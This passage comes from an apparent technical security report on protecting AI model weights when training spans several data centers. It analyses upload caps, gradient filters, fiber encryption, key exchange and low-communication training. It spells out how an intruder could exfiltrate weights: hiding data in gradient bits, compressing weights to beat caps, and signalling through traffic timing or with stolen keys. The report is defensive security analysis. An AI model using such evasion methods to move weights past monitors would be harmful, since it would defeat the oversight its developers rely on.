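Any link fast enough for ordinary data-parallel training can also carry a full copy of the weights within about one step, because the gradient has one number for each weight. At 3.2 Tbps, the example model's 4 TB of weights would take 10 seconds. One of Epoch AI's 6 Pbps links could carry them in about 5 milliseconds, and the 72-trillion-weight model in a fifth of a second. Links of this size are no longer only hypothetical, since Meta gives capacities of 16 to 48 Pbps between pairs of regions for the switching layer that joins its newest clusters.

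Pipeline parallelism does not remove the problem. In the example, sending 1.9 TB per 10-second step requires an average of about 1.5 Tbps, and a link that fast could carry all the weights in 21 seconds.

In reinforcement learning, the link may carry the model's full weights as part of normal operation. Some companies train the model at one site while chips at another run it to attempt the tasks, and the second site needs new weights after each update. Somebody monitoring such a link would therefore see complete copies of the model pass as legitimate traffic. *TensorHub* (2026) tested such transfers between two data centers, over connections of 200 Gbps per machine. Each GPU at the receiving site waited 7.8 seconds for new weights with a straightforward method. Sending the weights across once and then sharing them locally cut the wait to 2.5 seconds, and only the first group of GPUs had to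 wait.

Stealing the model would probably take longer in practice, because thousands of machines would have to read and send their slices of it at the same time. But a thief would hardly need to be fast, since the run lasts for months and the copy would take about 17 minutes with only 1% of the 3.2 Tbps link.

A thief would gain little just by moving the weights to the second training site, particularly under data parallelism, where that site already has a full copy. The link's capacity is dangerous if data sent over it can also reach somewhere else. A spy might tap the fiber along its route, or an intruder might redirect traffic through a backbone that also serves other data centers, as Microsoft's and Google's do.

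## Whether traffic between sites can be inspected or capped

A company that needs a fast link between two training sites could try to make it safer by capping or inspecting the data that crosses it. A cap works well on most connections out of a secure site because nearly everything that has to leave, with the major exception of synchronization traffic, is tiny compared with the model.

### The cap on a weight enclave

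A limit on outgoing data works however the thief got in. If only 10 gigabytes leave a data center, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes over its network, as *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024) made an early case for using such limits against model theft. They suit this purpose because a frontier model is a very large file, unlike emails and source code, which are small enough to slip out unnoticed.

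Anthropic introduced what it called preliminary controls on outbound traffic when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The controls also helped security systems detect unusually heavy traffic, which they could then block. Anthropic expected to lower the limits over time until it would be very difficult to steal model weights before being detected.

The hardware limit on each weight enclave in the draft SL5 standard has a more ambitious aim. Thiergart and colleagues want theft of the model to take too long even if nobody notices. The limit has to be in hardware because an intruder who controls the enclave's computers could switch off a limit set in software. The draft gives no figure, and leaves each laboratory to choose one based on the size of its model and the attackers it expects. The arithmetic is simple:

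**time to steal the model = size of the stolen copy ÷ permitted rate**

The example model from the previous section takes up 32 trillion bits, at 16 bits per weight. With traffic capped at one million bits per second (1 Mbps), stealing it would take about 32 million seconds, or about a year.

A connection capped at 1 Mbps is slower than most home internet connections, but it is plenty for text. Brown, Rivera and colleagues assume in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) that a typical user of a text-only model receives 10 pages a day, or 240,000 bits. At that rate, 1 Mbps would serve 360,000 people, far more than any laboratory employs. It would serve about 7,000 if each person also generated one image a day, and nine if each then added half an hour of voice and half an hour of video. A laboratory can send out less data by processing results inside the enclave. Thiergart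 and colleagues suggest removing the model's reasoning before an answer leaves, or sending out only the plan of an experiment for a less capable model to carry out.

A thief can also send less data by compressing the weights. At 4 bits per weight, which is common when companies run finished models, the theft would take about three months instead of a year. Ordinary compression has to leave the model fast to run, but a thief can compress further, accept a damaged copy and repair it later with some extra training. Brown and colleagues compressed a model with 1.5 billion weights to 1.15 bits per weight, then retrained it on a billion tokens, about 0.01% of its original training data. It scored 54.9% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 56.5% before compression.

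Their results were worse for a larger model with 7 billion weights, which fell from 70.5% to 61.2% at 2.26 bits per weight, although they gave it only a twentieth as much retraining. They suspect that very large models compress better still, perhaps to a tenth of a bit per weight, but they base this on the numerical error in the compressed weights, not on tests of a working model. A cautious designer might plan for one bit per weight. The thief would then need only 23 days at 1 Mbps, and the laboratory would have to lower the cap to about 60 kilobits per second (kbps) to make the theft take a year again.

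Delaying a theft by a year may help the laboratory because the model may go out of date, which would make the theft less worthwhile, or because somebody may notice the theft. If the defenders have a fixed chance p of detecting the theft each day, a theft that takes T days has a (1 − p)^T chance of going undetected. With the 0.1% daily chance that Brown and colleagues assume, a year-long theft would go undetected 69% of the time. With a daily chance of 1%, it would go undetected less than 3% of the time. A cap is therefore much more valuable to a laboratory that also monitors its network well.

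### Synchronization under a cap

Thiergart and colleagues state that the cap depends on the protected model being much larger than the outputs that need to leave the enclave. Where it is not, they write, "alternative controls are required".

Traffic between sites training the same model can't be capped at 1 Mbps in practice, because each synchronization exchanges about as much data as the model contains. The example run averages 3.2 Tbps, about three million times the cap, so a single training step under the cap would take a year.

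Loosening the cap does not help, because stealing the model would still take only as long as one synchronization. The table shows this for the example model.

| Cap | One synchronization, or theft of the full weights | Theft at 4 bits per weight | Theft at 1 bit per weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2 Tbps | 10 seconds | 2.5 seconds | 0.6 seconds |
| 900 Mbps | 10 hours | 2.5 hours | 37 minutes |
| 8 Mbps | 46 days | 12 days | 3 days |
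| 1 Mbps | 1 year | 3 months | 23 days |
| 60 kbps | 17 years | 4 years | 1 year |

The two middle rates, 900 Mbps and 8 Mbps, come from proposals that use caps for the opposite purpose, to stop people from training. Under an international agreement, for example, a country might let inspectors confirm that its chips run only finished models. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that a limit under which the gradients take 10 hours to transfer might be enough to deter training across separate groups of chips. For the example model, that limit is about 900 Mbps, which would let a thief steal the whole model overnight.

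Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, propose a limit of one megabyte per second (8 Mbps) between servers. They tested the idea on two servers with two GPUs each. Training sent about 2 gigabytes per second between the servers, while running a finished model on text averaged around 10 kilobytes per second. The test was small, but they estimated a similar gap, roughly 100,000 to one, for a model with 671 billion weights. They concluded that a hard limit of one megabyte per second would keep the training runs from finishing in a reasonable time. The same limit would still allow someone to steal the example model in 46 days. As a company tightens a cap, ordinary training therefore becomes impractical long before theft does.

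The methods that Thiergart and colleagues suggest for reducing other outputs don't work here. The laboratory can't keep the gradient inside the enclave, because the other site needs it, and can't summarize it much further, because each site has already added up the contributions of its own chips. Sending 4 bits per number instead of 16 would still leave the traffic at 800,000 times the cap. The laboratory would have to synchronize far less often or ship disks, and either would change how the model trains.

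This may explain part of a disagreement among the security experts RAND consulted for its 2024 report. RAND found "heated debate" about limiting the output of systems that can access the weights. Some experts thought it extremely useful and easy to tolerate, while others thought it ineffective and very harmful to legitimate work. The supporters have the better case for a site that only runs a finished model and answers in text. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes such sites, with data diodes and strictly separated systems, and says companies could build them with existing technology. But the design depends on fixed software and limited connections, which a training run across several sites does not have.

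### What a filter can check

If a company can't slow the link down, it can examine the traffic. Training traffic is unusually regular, with the same machines exchanging arrays of the same size at nearly the same intervals for weeks. A filter can therefore check that every message has the expected format and size, arrives on schedule and goes only to the right machine. It would quickly catch a thief who simply sent a checkpoint across the link as an extra file.

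A more careful thief would hide the stolen data inside the gradients. Hiding data in something that looks ordinary is called steganography. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a picture whose least significant bits carry a secret message. The picture looks unchanged, but a recipient who knows how the message was hidden can read it.

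Gradients can hide much more data than pictures or text can. Their values depend on the batch of training data, and the last few bits of each number are nearly random and matter little to the training. Well-encrypted data also looks random, so a filter that checks only the gradient has almost nothing to compare it with. If hidden data took up one bit of each 16-bit number, the example model's weights could cross the link in 16 steps, or less than three minutes.

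Statistical tests might catch some data hidden in gradients, since the low-order bits of a real gradient probably aren't perfectly random. But a thief who has broken into the training system can study real gradients and shape the hidden data to match. Rinberg and colleagues describe the same problem in text. A filter can flag long strings of digits or improbable wording, but a capable attacker can avoid both. They note that hidden data can, in principle, take up nearly all of the randomness in a model's answers.

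A company could try to destroy hidden data by rounding off the low-order bits or adding noise at the edge of the site. Engineers may resist this. Li and colleagues write that Meta considers only lossless ways of reducing traffic between buildings, so as not to interfere with researchers' work on improving and debugging models. Rounding or noise may also fail against a thief who spreads each piece of hidden data over many numbers. Brown and colleagues used a similar technique to hide a 128-bit label in one layer of a model so that its owner could trace a stolen copy. After further training had changed the weights, up to 3% of the stored bits were wrong, but an error-correcting code recovered the label perfectly. They did not test whether the label would survive deliberate attempts to remove it, and 128 bits is very little data. But a thief on a multi-terabit link would have enough bandwidth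 for the same redundancy.

#### Recomputing the traffic

A stronger check is to repeat the computation and compare the results. Rinberg and colleagues developed this check for models that answer users. A separate, trusted computer runs the same model on the same prompt, with the same random choices, and measures how plausible each word of the answer is. A thief who changes words to encode data produces answers the model would have been unlikely to give. On a model with 30 billion weights, the method cut the share of traffic that could carry stolen data to less than 0.5%, which would slow a theft more than 200-fold.

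One of two reasons to expect worse results for gradients is the computation needed to check them. Checking an answer takes less computing time than writing it, because the checking computer already has the whole text and can process all the words at once, while the model had to produce them one by one. Gradients have no such shortcut, and recomputing one takes as much work as computing it the first time, so a company would need to roughly double the size of its cluster to check everything.

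Rounding also makes gradients hard to inspect. Two runs of the same computation on large numbers of chips often differ slightly, because the chips may add up the same numbers in a different order. Most of these differences disappear when a model picks a word, since a tiny change in the probabilities seldom changes the choice. But they remain in the low-order bits of a gradient, where a thief would want to hide data.

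Even if the 0.5% figure did carry over, it would be far too high. Half a percent of 3.2 Tbps is 16 Gbps, and at that rate the full weights would cross in 33 minutes. To match a 1 Mbps cap, inspection would have to limit hidden data to about one part in three million of the traffic.

If engineers could make training exactly reproducible, so that every chip gave the same result down to the last bit, a checker could recompute gradients and reject any number that differed at all. Random spot checks could be enough, because a thief moving terabytes would have to alter so many numbers that the checks would probably find some of them. This looks like the most promising way to inspect gradients, though somebody would have to show that it works on a cluster of 100,000 chips without slowing it down badly. The spot checks would also have to be fast, because the theft could be over in minutes.

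Inspection also conflicts with another part of the SL5 draft. Thiergart and colleagues want data to stay encrypted until it is inside the AI chip that will use it, so that even a compromised server can't read it. A filter at the edge of the site would then receive only encrypted data. To inspect the gradients, the company would have to decrypt them at the filter, which would create a new place where data could be stolen. In Meta's production setup, the weights also cross between buildings, so the filter would handle the entire model in readable form.

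### Whether an internal link is an exit

The link between sites may not need a cap or a filter if both sites are behind the same defenses. Under data parallelism, the second site already has a copy of the weights, so a thief who smuggles them there still has to get them out. On this view, the fast link is internal wiring, and the cap belongs on the outer boundary around both sites, where connections to the rest of the laboratory can be slow. The SL5 draft already treats the cables within an enclave this way, capping only what flows out.

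This is a good argument, but it depends on an outer boundary that encloses both sites and everything between them. Microsoft's Wisconsin and Atlanta sites, for example, share a backbone with the rest of its cloud, so the boundary would have to enclose a large part of Azure until Microsoft separated the sites from that backbone.

The cap would also have to cover every way out of every site. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* points out that stolen weights could leave through the main network, the separate networks that operators use to manage the servers, or covert channels. A very slow leak may be tolerable. MIRI Technical Governance Team's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* calculates that a model with 70 billion weights, at 8 bits each, would take more than three years to steal at 5 kbps. At that rate, this report's example model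 would take about 200 years, or 13 if the thief compressed it to one bit per weight.

The cap would also have to cover all the sites combined, because a thief with access to several could take a different part of the model from each. In Epoch AI's hypothetical training run across 23 sites, a separate cap of 1 Mbps at each site would let a thief with access to all of them copy the whole model in 16 days. To make the theft take a year, the laboratory would have to cap each site at about 43 kbps.

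#### The weakest site

The main objection to this view is that the whole run is then only as secure as its least secure site. RAND makes the general point that good security around one copy of the weights is little use if a less secure copy exists elsewhere, and under data parallelism every site has a copy. Suppose that each site has a 2% chance per year of a successful break-in, and that the break-ins are independent. The yearly chance of the model being stolen is then about 4% with two sites and 37% with 23. The 2% is invented, and real sites would share some flaws, which makes the total less predictable, but adding sites still gives a thief more chances.

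This is mostly an objection to keeping several copies, though, which the draft allows as long as no network connects the enclaves directly. A laboratory that carries the weights between enclaves on encrypted disks has as many copies to protect as one that sends them over a cable.

The cable adds a route between the sites, so an intruder who gets into the least secure one could try to use it to break into the others. This matters most with pipeline parallelism, where each site holds only some of the model's layers and a thief would want the rest. The route also matters for sabotage, because corrupted gradients from one site would alter the model at every site within a step.

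Simple filters are more useful against a spreading intruder than against hidden data. If the device at the edge of a site accepts only arrays of numbers, of a fixed size and from a known machine, an intruder at another site has few ways to send commands or programs through it. The software that reads the arrays could still have a flaw, but that software can be small enough for specialists to examine closely. The filter would not stop corrupted gradients, which have the same format as correct ones.

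When the concern is theft and training uses data parallelism, the case for treating the link between sites as internal is therefore stronger than the draft's ban suggests, provided every site meets the same standard. A company would have to show that nobody can read or alter the traffic on the fiber between sites, which the draft leaves as an open question. It would not have to prove that its gradients contain nothing hidden, which may be impossible.

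## Encrypting and guarding the fiber between sites

To treat the link between two training sites as internal wiring, a company has to protect a cable that may run for hundreds of kilometers across land it doesn't control. It can limit how many outsiders handle the signal by choosing who owns and operates the fiber. It can also encrypt the traffic, so that a spy who reaches the signal learns little from it. The company has to rely mainly on encryption, because no form of ownership keeps spies away from the whole route.

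### Who can reach the signal

Most organizations that need a long-distance connection lease capacity from a carrier. The carrier owns the cable and the lasers, puts many customers' signals on the same fiber, and gives each customer a port at each end. This arrangement does little to keep outsiders away from a customer's signal. Thiergart and colleagues reproduce guidance from NIST, the US standards agency, that a carrier's customers share network components and management systems, which may add risk "despite contract security provisions". A spy who broke into the management system might copy or reroute a customer's signal without going near the cable.

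A company can instead lease dark fiber, fiber that the carrier has laid but doesn't light. The company attaches its own lasers and receivers, so the carrier's transmission equipment no longer handles the data, and other customers' traffic stays on other strands. But the carrier's staff still repair the cable and often have access to the equipment huts along it.

Laying a new cable also removes the carrier, but the owner will probably hire contractors to dig the trenches and fix breaks. Fiber miles usually count each strand in a cable separately, so Microsoft's 120,000 miles probably cover much shorter routes, but those routes are still far too long to watch continuously.

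Light fades as it travels, so a long cable needs an amplifier roughly every 80 to 100 kilometers, usually in a small unstaffed hut. A cable between Microsoft's Wisconsin and Atlanta sites would need about a dozen, and the 4,800-kilometer network in Epoch AI's hypothetical run would need 50 or 60. Installers also splice the cable every few kilometers, because it comes on reels of limited length.

A spy can tap a fiber by bending it until a little light escapes, or by opening a splice and inserting a splitter. The fiber may be easier to tap at an amplifier hut, since amplifiers often have a monitoring port that outputs a small share of the light for technicians. Sensors can detect an unexpected loss of light, which would catch a clumsy tap. But a spy might avoid detection by taking very little light, or by installing the tap during an outage that looks like an ordinary repair.

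An attacker could also get in through the equipment that amplifies and switches the light, because its operators can reach it remotely. NIST validates the cryptographic parts of such equipment under a standard called FIPS 140-3, which has four levels. Level 1 requires no special physical protection, and Level 2 requires seals or coatings that show tampering. A Level 3 device must resist tampering and, in general, erase its keys if someone opens it. NIST's *Certificate #4860* puts a family of Nokia optical switches and line equipment at Level 1 overall. Level 1 is tolerable if the traffic is already encrypted when it reaches the equipment, because an intruder who controls the equipment can then copy, divert or stop the signal but can't read it.

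### Where to encrypt

The fastest option is to encrypt inside the optical modem, which turns data into light. Ciena's *WaveLogic 6 Extreme 2 x 1.6T 8 x QSFP-DD/QSFP-DD800 Encryption Module* encrypts up to 3.2 Tbps, the average rate of the 2-trillion-weight example. Everything along the route then carries only encrypted light. But the data reaches the modem unencrypted, so the company has to trust whoever runs the modem. On leased capacity the carrier runs it, so optical encryption would protect the traffic from everyone except the carrier. It is therefore much more useful on dark fiber or fiber the company owns.

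MACsec, a standard for encrypting Ethernet traffic between two directly connected ports, works one stage earlier, in the router or switch. According to Computer Weekly, Broadcom's Jericho4, a router chip for linking AI sites more than 100 kilometers apart, supports MACsec at full speed on every port. MACsec protects one hop at a time, so any router along the way decrypts the traffic and encrypts it again. Even on a direct link, the company has to trust a complicated machine that its network staff manage remotely. An intruder who takes over that machine may be able to read the traffic or turn off the encryption.

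A separate inline encryptor does only one job and runs much less software, so specialists can examine it more thoroughly. Because it sits between the router and the line, the company doesn't have to trust the carrier or the optical equipment with readable data. Thales says in a 2026 brochure that its fastest model runs at 100 Gbps and adds less than 2 microseconds of delay.

| Where the encryption happens | Speed | Added delay | FIPS 140-3 level | Who could read the data |
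|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optical modem (Ciena) | 3.2 Tbps per module | "Ultra-low", no figure given | 2 | Whoever controls the modem or the routers |
| Router with MACsec (Broadcom Jericho4) | 3.2 Tbps per combined port | No figure given | Depends on the router | Whoever controls any router on the path |
| Separate encryptor (Thales) | 100 Gbps per device | Under 2 microseconds | 3 | Whoever controls the encryptor or the systems behind it |

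Separate encryptors add too little delay to be worth avoiding for that reason. Four of them, two in series at each end, would add less than 8 microseconds to a trip from Wisconsin to Atlanta that already takes at least 5,500.

The harder choice is between speed and validation level. NIST's *Certificate #4869* covers a family of encryptors validated at Level 3 that run at up to 100 Gbps. NIST's *Certificate #4913* (2024) covers a Ciena modem that encrypts 800 Gbps on one channel, but only at Level 2, and the certificate is listed as expiring on December 8, 2026. Ciena's Paulina Gomez also says the company's encryption products, which now reach 1.6 Tbps per channel, are certified at Level 2.

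The difference between Levels 2 and 3 may matter less here than it seems. Much of it concerns attacks by someone with physical access to the device, and the SL5 design keeps the device in a guarded room where nobody is allowed to be alone. Neither level shows that the device would withstand a remote attack by a state that has found a previously unknown flaw in its software.

### The SL5 rules

For links outside the weight enclaves, such as the one to a remote office, Thiergart and colleagues require at least two inline encryptors in series, both validated to Level 3 or higher. The two must come from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one product doesn't expose the traffic. They take this idea from the US National Security Agency's (NSA) "Rule of Two". If a company persuaded them to allow fast links between enclaves, these rules would be the natural starting point.

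Buyers could break the two-supplier rule by accident. Senetas, an Australian company, makes the Level 3 encryptors in Certificate #4869, and NIST lists Thales as their distributor. A company that put a Senetas device in series with its Thales counterpart would have two copies of the same design, with the same flaws.

Thiergart and colleagues want encryption to detect changes as well as hide the data, because a saboteur could otherwise corrupt gradients in transit. The Senetas devices offer three modes of AES, the standard cipher for this kind of link. GCM attaches a tag to each message that reveals any alteration, but CFB and CTR provide no such check by themselves. Thales also advertises a "zero-overhead" option, which presumably leaves out the tag, so an operator who chose it to save a little capacity would lose the protection against sabotage.

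#### Protected cable

All enclave traffic that leaves the secure area must also travel in a protected distribution system, meaning hardened conduit with alarms. This rule would be much harder to meet over a long distance. US government rules for secure rooms require such conduit only for unencrypted traffic, but Thiergart and colleagues extend the requirement to encrypted traffic between buildings. They describe it as a measure for "nearby connections", so they probably didn't have a 1,100-kilometer cable in mind. As worded, though, it would still apply if they dropped the ban on connecting enclaves.

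Cost alone wouldn't rule out hardened conduit. Epoch AI puts the cost of ordinary burial at $53,000 per kilometer. If hardened conduit cost ten times as much, a cable from Wisconsin to Atlanta would cost about $580 million, which is small compared with the price of the data centers.

An alarm helps only if somebody arrives in time. For secure rooms where secret material lies in the open, the draft calls for a response within five minutes. If the same limit applied to every point on the cable and guards drove at 60 kilometers per hour, the company would need a guard post every 10 kilometers, or about 110 posts. On one campus, a single guard force could cover all the conduit, so the limit would be easier to meet between neighboring buildings than between distant sites.

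### How many encryptors a link needs

The number of encryption devices needed depends on the link's peak rate, and therefore heavily on the training schedule. The calculation below uses devices that encrypt 400 Gbps in each direction.

**encryptors per link end = peak rate ÷ speed of one device × number in series**

| Link | Peak rate | Single 400 Gbps devices | 400 Gbps devices in series pairs | 100 Gbps devices in series pairs |
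|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-site example, sending constantly | 3.2 Tbps | 8 | 16 | 64 |
| Two-site example, silent during the forward pass | 4.8 Tbps | 12 | 24 | 96 |
| One link in Epoch AI's network, traffic spread over the step | 240 Tbps | 600 | 1,200 | 4,800 |
| The same link as designed | 6 Pbps | 15,000 | 30,000 | 120,000 |

The two-site example needs very few encryptors, even with the 100 Gbps devices that already have Level 3 validation. The 10-gigawatt network has 23 links with two ends each, so at the full 6 Pbps it would need about 1.4 million devices. In *Major Milestone*, Viasat, one of the main makers of encryptors for classified US networks, announced that it had delivered its 100,000th such device. A single link end would need nearly a third of that number.

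Encryption would also take up a lot of space. The densest encryptors for classified networks handle 800 Gbps per rack slot. At 42 slots per rack, the series pairs at each end of a 6 Pbps link would fill about 360 racks, and each site in the ring would need twice that because it has two link ends. Epoch AI estimates that the smallest site would hold about 1,530 racks of AI servers, so it would need almost one rack of encryptors for every two racks of servers. Spreading the traffic over the whole training step would reduce the encryptors to about 29 racks per site.

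Failures also increase with the number of devices. If each device failed once in 20 years on average (an invented figure), a link end with 30,000 devices would have about four failures a day, and one with 1,200 would have about five a month. An encryptor should stop all traffic when it fails, since otherwise it might pass data unencrypted. When two encryptors are used in series, a failure in either can therefore take down the channel. Thiergart and colleagues list how to design backups for such encryptors as an open question. A company with thousands of channels would need spares that take over automatically, because one stalled channel can hold up an entire synchronization.

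Optical encryption needs far fewer devices. At 3.2 Tbps each, one end of a 240 Tbps link would need 75 modules. These modules don't meet the draft's Level 3 rule, but a company could add them as a third layer beneath the two encryptors, and they would take up little space.

The AI chips could add another layer of encryption. Thiergart and colleagues already want the chips to encrypt whatever they exchange with each other. If that worked between sites, a spy who broke both encryptors would get only more encrypted data. It would also spread the encryption work over hundreds of thousands of chips that the company has to buy anyway. Current chips don't meet all of the draft's requirements, so relying on this layer alone would be risky.

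### The classified precedent

Governments have long sent secrets over lines they don't control. General Dynamics Mission Systems' *TACLANE-10G (KG-175X) Encryptor* describes a device that protects information classified up to Top Secret, including intelligence compartments, over government and commercial networks. At the device's speed of 10 Gbps, one synchronization of the 2-trillion-weight example would take 53 minutes.

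Newer devices come much closer to what training needs. Viasat's *KG-142 Ethernet Data Encryptor (EDE-CIS)* has the same clearance and handles 200 Gbps in total, or about 100 Gbps in each direction, which would cut the exchange to a little over five minutes. It uses a version of MACsec, much the same method as a router, so its added security comes from isolating the encryption in a separate box. In 2022, the NSA hired General Dynamics to develop a certifiable 400 Gbps device, according to ASDNews' *GDMS Receives NSA Contract for High Assurance Ethernet Encryptor*. General Dynamics Mission Systems now offers a 400 Gbps module, two of which fit in one rack slot, according to its *TACLANE E-Series High Speed Encryption Solutions*. Eight modules in parallel would match the 3.2 Tbps average.

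This is the best evidence that encryption can protect a long link from a state. Foreign intelligence services have strong reasons to attack these networks, and the US government still trusts encryption to protect its secrets on commercial lines. It is weaker evidence about a private company's link, because the devices have NSA Type 1 certification, a higher standard than FIPS 140-3 Level 3, and only the government and its contractors can get them. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that a laboratory might prefer Type 1 devices if the government cooperated, and leave open whether Level 3 is enough. Governments also rarely announce that an adversary has broken their encryption, so outsiders see the successes more easily than the failures.

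If the weights cross a training link at every step, a few seconds of readable traffic could contain the whole model. That would also make the link a more concentrated target than most classified networks.

### Key exchange after the 2026 findings

AES, the symmetric cipher that encrypts the data, uses one key for both encryption and decryption, so two encryptors need the same secret key before they can communicate. They usually agree on this key over the link using public-key cryptography, which lets two parties create a shared secret even while someone is eavesdropping. A large quantum computer could break the public-key methods now in common use, but cryptographers expect AES with 256-bit keys to withstand one. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) identifies the algorithms for digital signatures and key establishment as the ones to replace.

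The replacement for key exchange is ML-KEM, a NIST standard based on mathematical structures called lattices. In November 2026 Anthropic published an AI-discovered quantum attack on some lattice problems. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of cryptographers, found that the attack needs vastly more computation against ML-KEM than older attacks, which are already far from practical. Ryan's *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (2026) also concludes that the results do not break lattice-based cryptography. But CIRG expects the attack to improve, and recommends using the highest security level an application can support, along with hybrids that combine methods based on different mathematics.

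The official response was to speed up the move to ML-KEM and related standards. On December 3, NIST (2026) said it remained confident in the standards and urged organizations to "aggressively accelerate" the transition. US agencies had warned a day earlier that AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affected some cryptography now in use but posed no immediate and widespread threat, according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026). The NSA told operators of classified networks to move faster and left the lattice standards unchanged.

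Neither the Senetas nor the Ciena certificate lists ML-KEM among its approved algorithms, so both cover only key exchange that a quantum computer could break. Gomez writes that a software upgrade can add post-quantum methods to Ciena's older 800 Gbps equipment. But a certificate applies to particular firmware versions, so a company that upgrades may have to wait for a new validation.

#### Recording now and decrypting later

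A spy could record encrypted traffic today and keep it until a quantum computer can recover the keys. How practical this is depends on what crosses the link. If only gradients do, the spy would need to know the starting weights and apply every update in order. At 4 TB per step and one step every 10 seconds, the spy would have to store about 3.5 million TB for a 100-day run. If the weights themselves cross, as in Meta's production system, the spy needs only the 4 TB from one step. The delay would make the stolen model less valuable, unless quantum computers arrive sooner than most people expect.

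#### Keys carried by hand

A company can use pre-shared keys so that its encryptors never have to agree on a key over the fiber. Its staff generate random keys in a secure room and carry copies to both ends of the link. A spy who taps the line then has no key exchange to record and later break with a quantum computer or a better lattice attack.

Exchanging encryption keys in person is practical for a training network because it has only a handful of sites with one owner, and couriers may already be carrying disks between them. It would be impractical on the internet, where every pair of strangers would have to meet first. Encryptors for classified networks support this method, including the General Dynamics Mission Systems models with 400 Gbps modules.

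If the devices use one pre-shared key for months, a thief who copies it can read everything recorded in that time. Changing keys often and destroying the old ones prevents this. A key is 256 bits, or 32 bytes, so a one-gigabyte file could hold a new key for every second of a year. Gomez says that Ciena's equipment already changes keys every second, though it would need suitable software to take them from such a file. A company could also combine a pre-shared key with one from ML-KEM, so that a spy would have to obtain both.

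The company also becomes responsible for making the keys truly random. NIST states that its validation of the Ciena modem gives no assurance about the strength of keys loaded from outside. Distributing pre-shared keys from a central server is convenient but can reintroduce some of the risk, because the server would be an obvious target. Nokia's system works this way, according to the trade magazine Pipeline. Even with pre-shared keys, the encryptors would still need vulnerable public-key signatures to check that a firmware update is genuine.

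The cipher looks safer than the key exchange. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported a new attack on a weakened form of AES with fewer rounds of scrambling, but the attack doesn't affect any production system.

### What encryption leaves exposed

A stolen key is probably a greater danger than a broken encryption algorithm. A cap on outgoing data hardly protects a key, because a key is so small. At 60 kbps, a 256-bit key could leave in about four milliseconds. Changing keys every second would hardly help against an intruder who stays in the system, since sending out the new keys would take only 256 bits per second for each channel. A spy with the keys and a tap on the fiber could then decrypt the link's traffic at full speed, without sending any of the weights through the capped connection. The keys therefore have to stay in hardware that never releases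 them, and the two encryptors should have separate keys controlled by different people.

Encryption also leaves the timing and volume of traffic visible. Somebody who saw 4 TB cross the link every 10 seconds could estimate the number of weights and the length of a step, and could tell when the run stopped. An intruder inside a site could vary the timing to signal to a spy outside, which would be slow but fast enough to send a key. The Senetas encryptors have a mode that removes such patterns, according to NIST. Devices generally do this by sending at a constant rate and filling the gaps with dummy data, which wastes little capacity on a dedicated fiber that would otherwise sit idle.

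Encryption can't stop anyone from cutting the cable. A run that synchronizes at every step would halt until repair crews fixed the break or the traffic moved to another route. A second cable would help against accidental damage, but an adversary who knew both routes could cut both. Such an attack would delay training but wouldn't expose the model, so a laboratory concerned mainly about theft might accept the risk.

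The encryptors protect data only between the two sites. An intruder who controls a server at either end can read the data before encryption or send harmful traffic through the encryptors to the other site.

### Whether a long link can withstand a state

Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether long links can be secured at all. A state could easily tap the fiber, so the answer depends mainly on the encryptors and their keys. Buying encryptors from two suppliers protects against independent mistakes, but an attacker with a budget of $1 billion could work on both products at once. Few manufacturers make fast, highly validated encryptors, so it would not be hard to guess which ones a laboratory had bought.

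Classified networks suggest that a government with its own certified equipment and cleared staff may be able to rely on encrypted fiber between sites. A private company using commercial devices would have a much stronger case for doing so if it also encrypted data in the AI chips and carried the keys by hand, because an attacker would then have to defeat several unrelated defenses. Nobody has publicly tested that combination at terabit speeds against a team with abilities close to a state's, so shipping disks remains the more cautious choice for now.

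## Training with rare synchronization or shipped disks

Shipping disks can replace a fast link between two training sites only if each site can train alone for hours or days and the sites can then merge their work into one good model. Researchers, many of them at Google, have developed a method called DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication) that lets sites train separately for shorter periods. At modest scale, it has cut traffic by a factor of several hundred with little loss of quality. But in these experiments the sites usually trained alone for at most a few hundred steps, and a day of frontier training takes thousands of steps.

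### How DiLoCo works

DiLoCo uses two optimizers, which are rules for turning a gradient into a change in the weights. Each site uses an ordinary one for its own training, and an outer optimizer combines the sites' work. The sites repeat the following round:

1. Every site starts with the same weights.
2. Each site trains alone for a fixed number of steps on its own share of the data.
3. Each site subtracts its new weights from the weights it started with. The result, called an outer gradient, has one number per weight and records the total change.
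4. The sites average their outer gradients, and the outer optimizer uses the average to update the shared weights.

As a formula:

**Δ = average over all sites of (starting weights − site's new weights)**

**v = μ × previous v + Δ**

**new shared weights = starting weights − η × (Δ + μ × v)**

Here v, known as momentum, is a running total of past changes, μ (often 0.9) sets how slowly old rounds fade from it, and η sets the size of the update. With μ = 0 and η = 1, the rule averages the sites' weights. If a weight starts at 1.00 and two sites move it to 1.04 and 1.08, the new value is 1.06. Momentum pushes the weight further if earlier rounds moved it in the same direction. Plain averaging performed poorly in the original experiments.

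The sites can't train alone forever because their models drift apart. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) explains that the average of diverged models is a worse estimate of the update that closely synchronized training would have made.

### Evidence on quality

*DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method and tested it on models with 60 to 400 million weights. In the main experiment, eight groups of chips, standing in for sites, trained a 150-million-weight model for 64,000 steps and exchanged weight changes every 500 steps. The model's perplexity, which measures how badly it predicts text, was 15.02. An ordinary data-parallel run with the same amount of computing and data reached 15.30, so communicating 500 times less did no visible harm. With an exchange every 1,000 steps, however, perplexity was 2.9% higher than with one every 50.

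*Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) extended the tests to models with 10 billion weights, mostly with 30 steps between exchanges. At that size, two groups had 0.2% lower loss (the prediction error that training tries to reduce) than ordinary training, and four groups had 0.3% higher loss.

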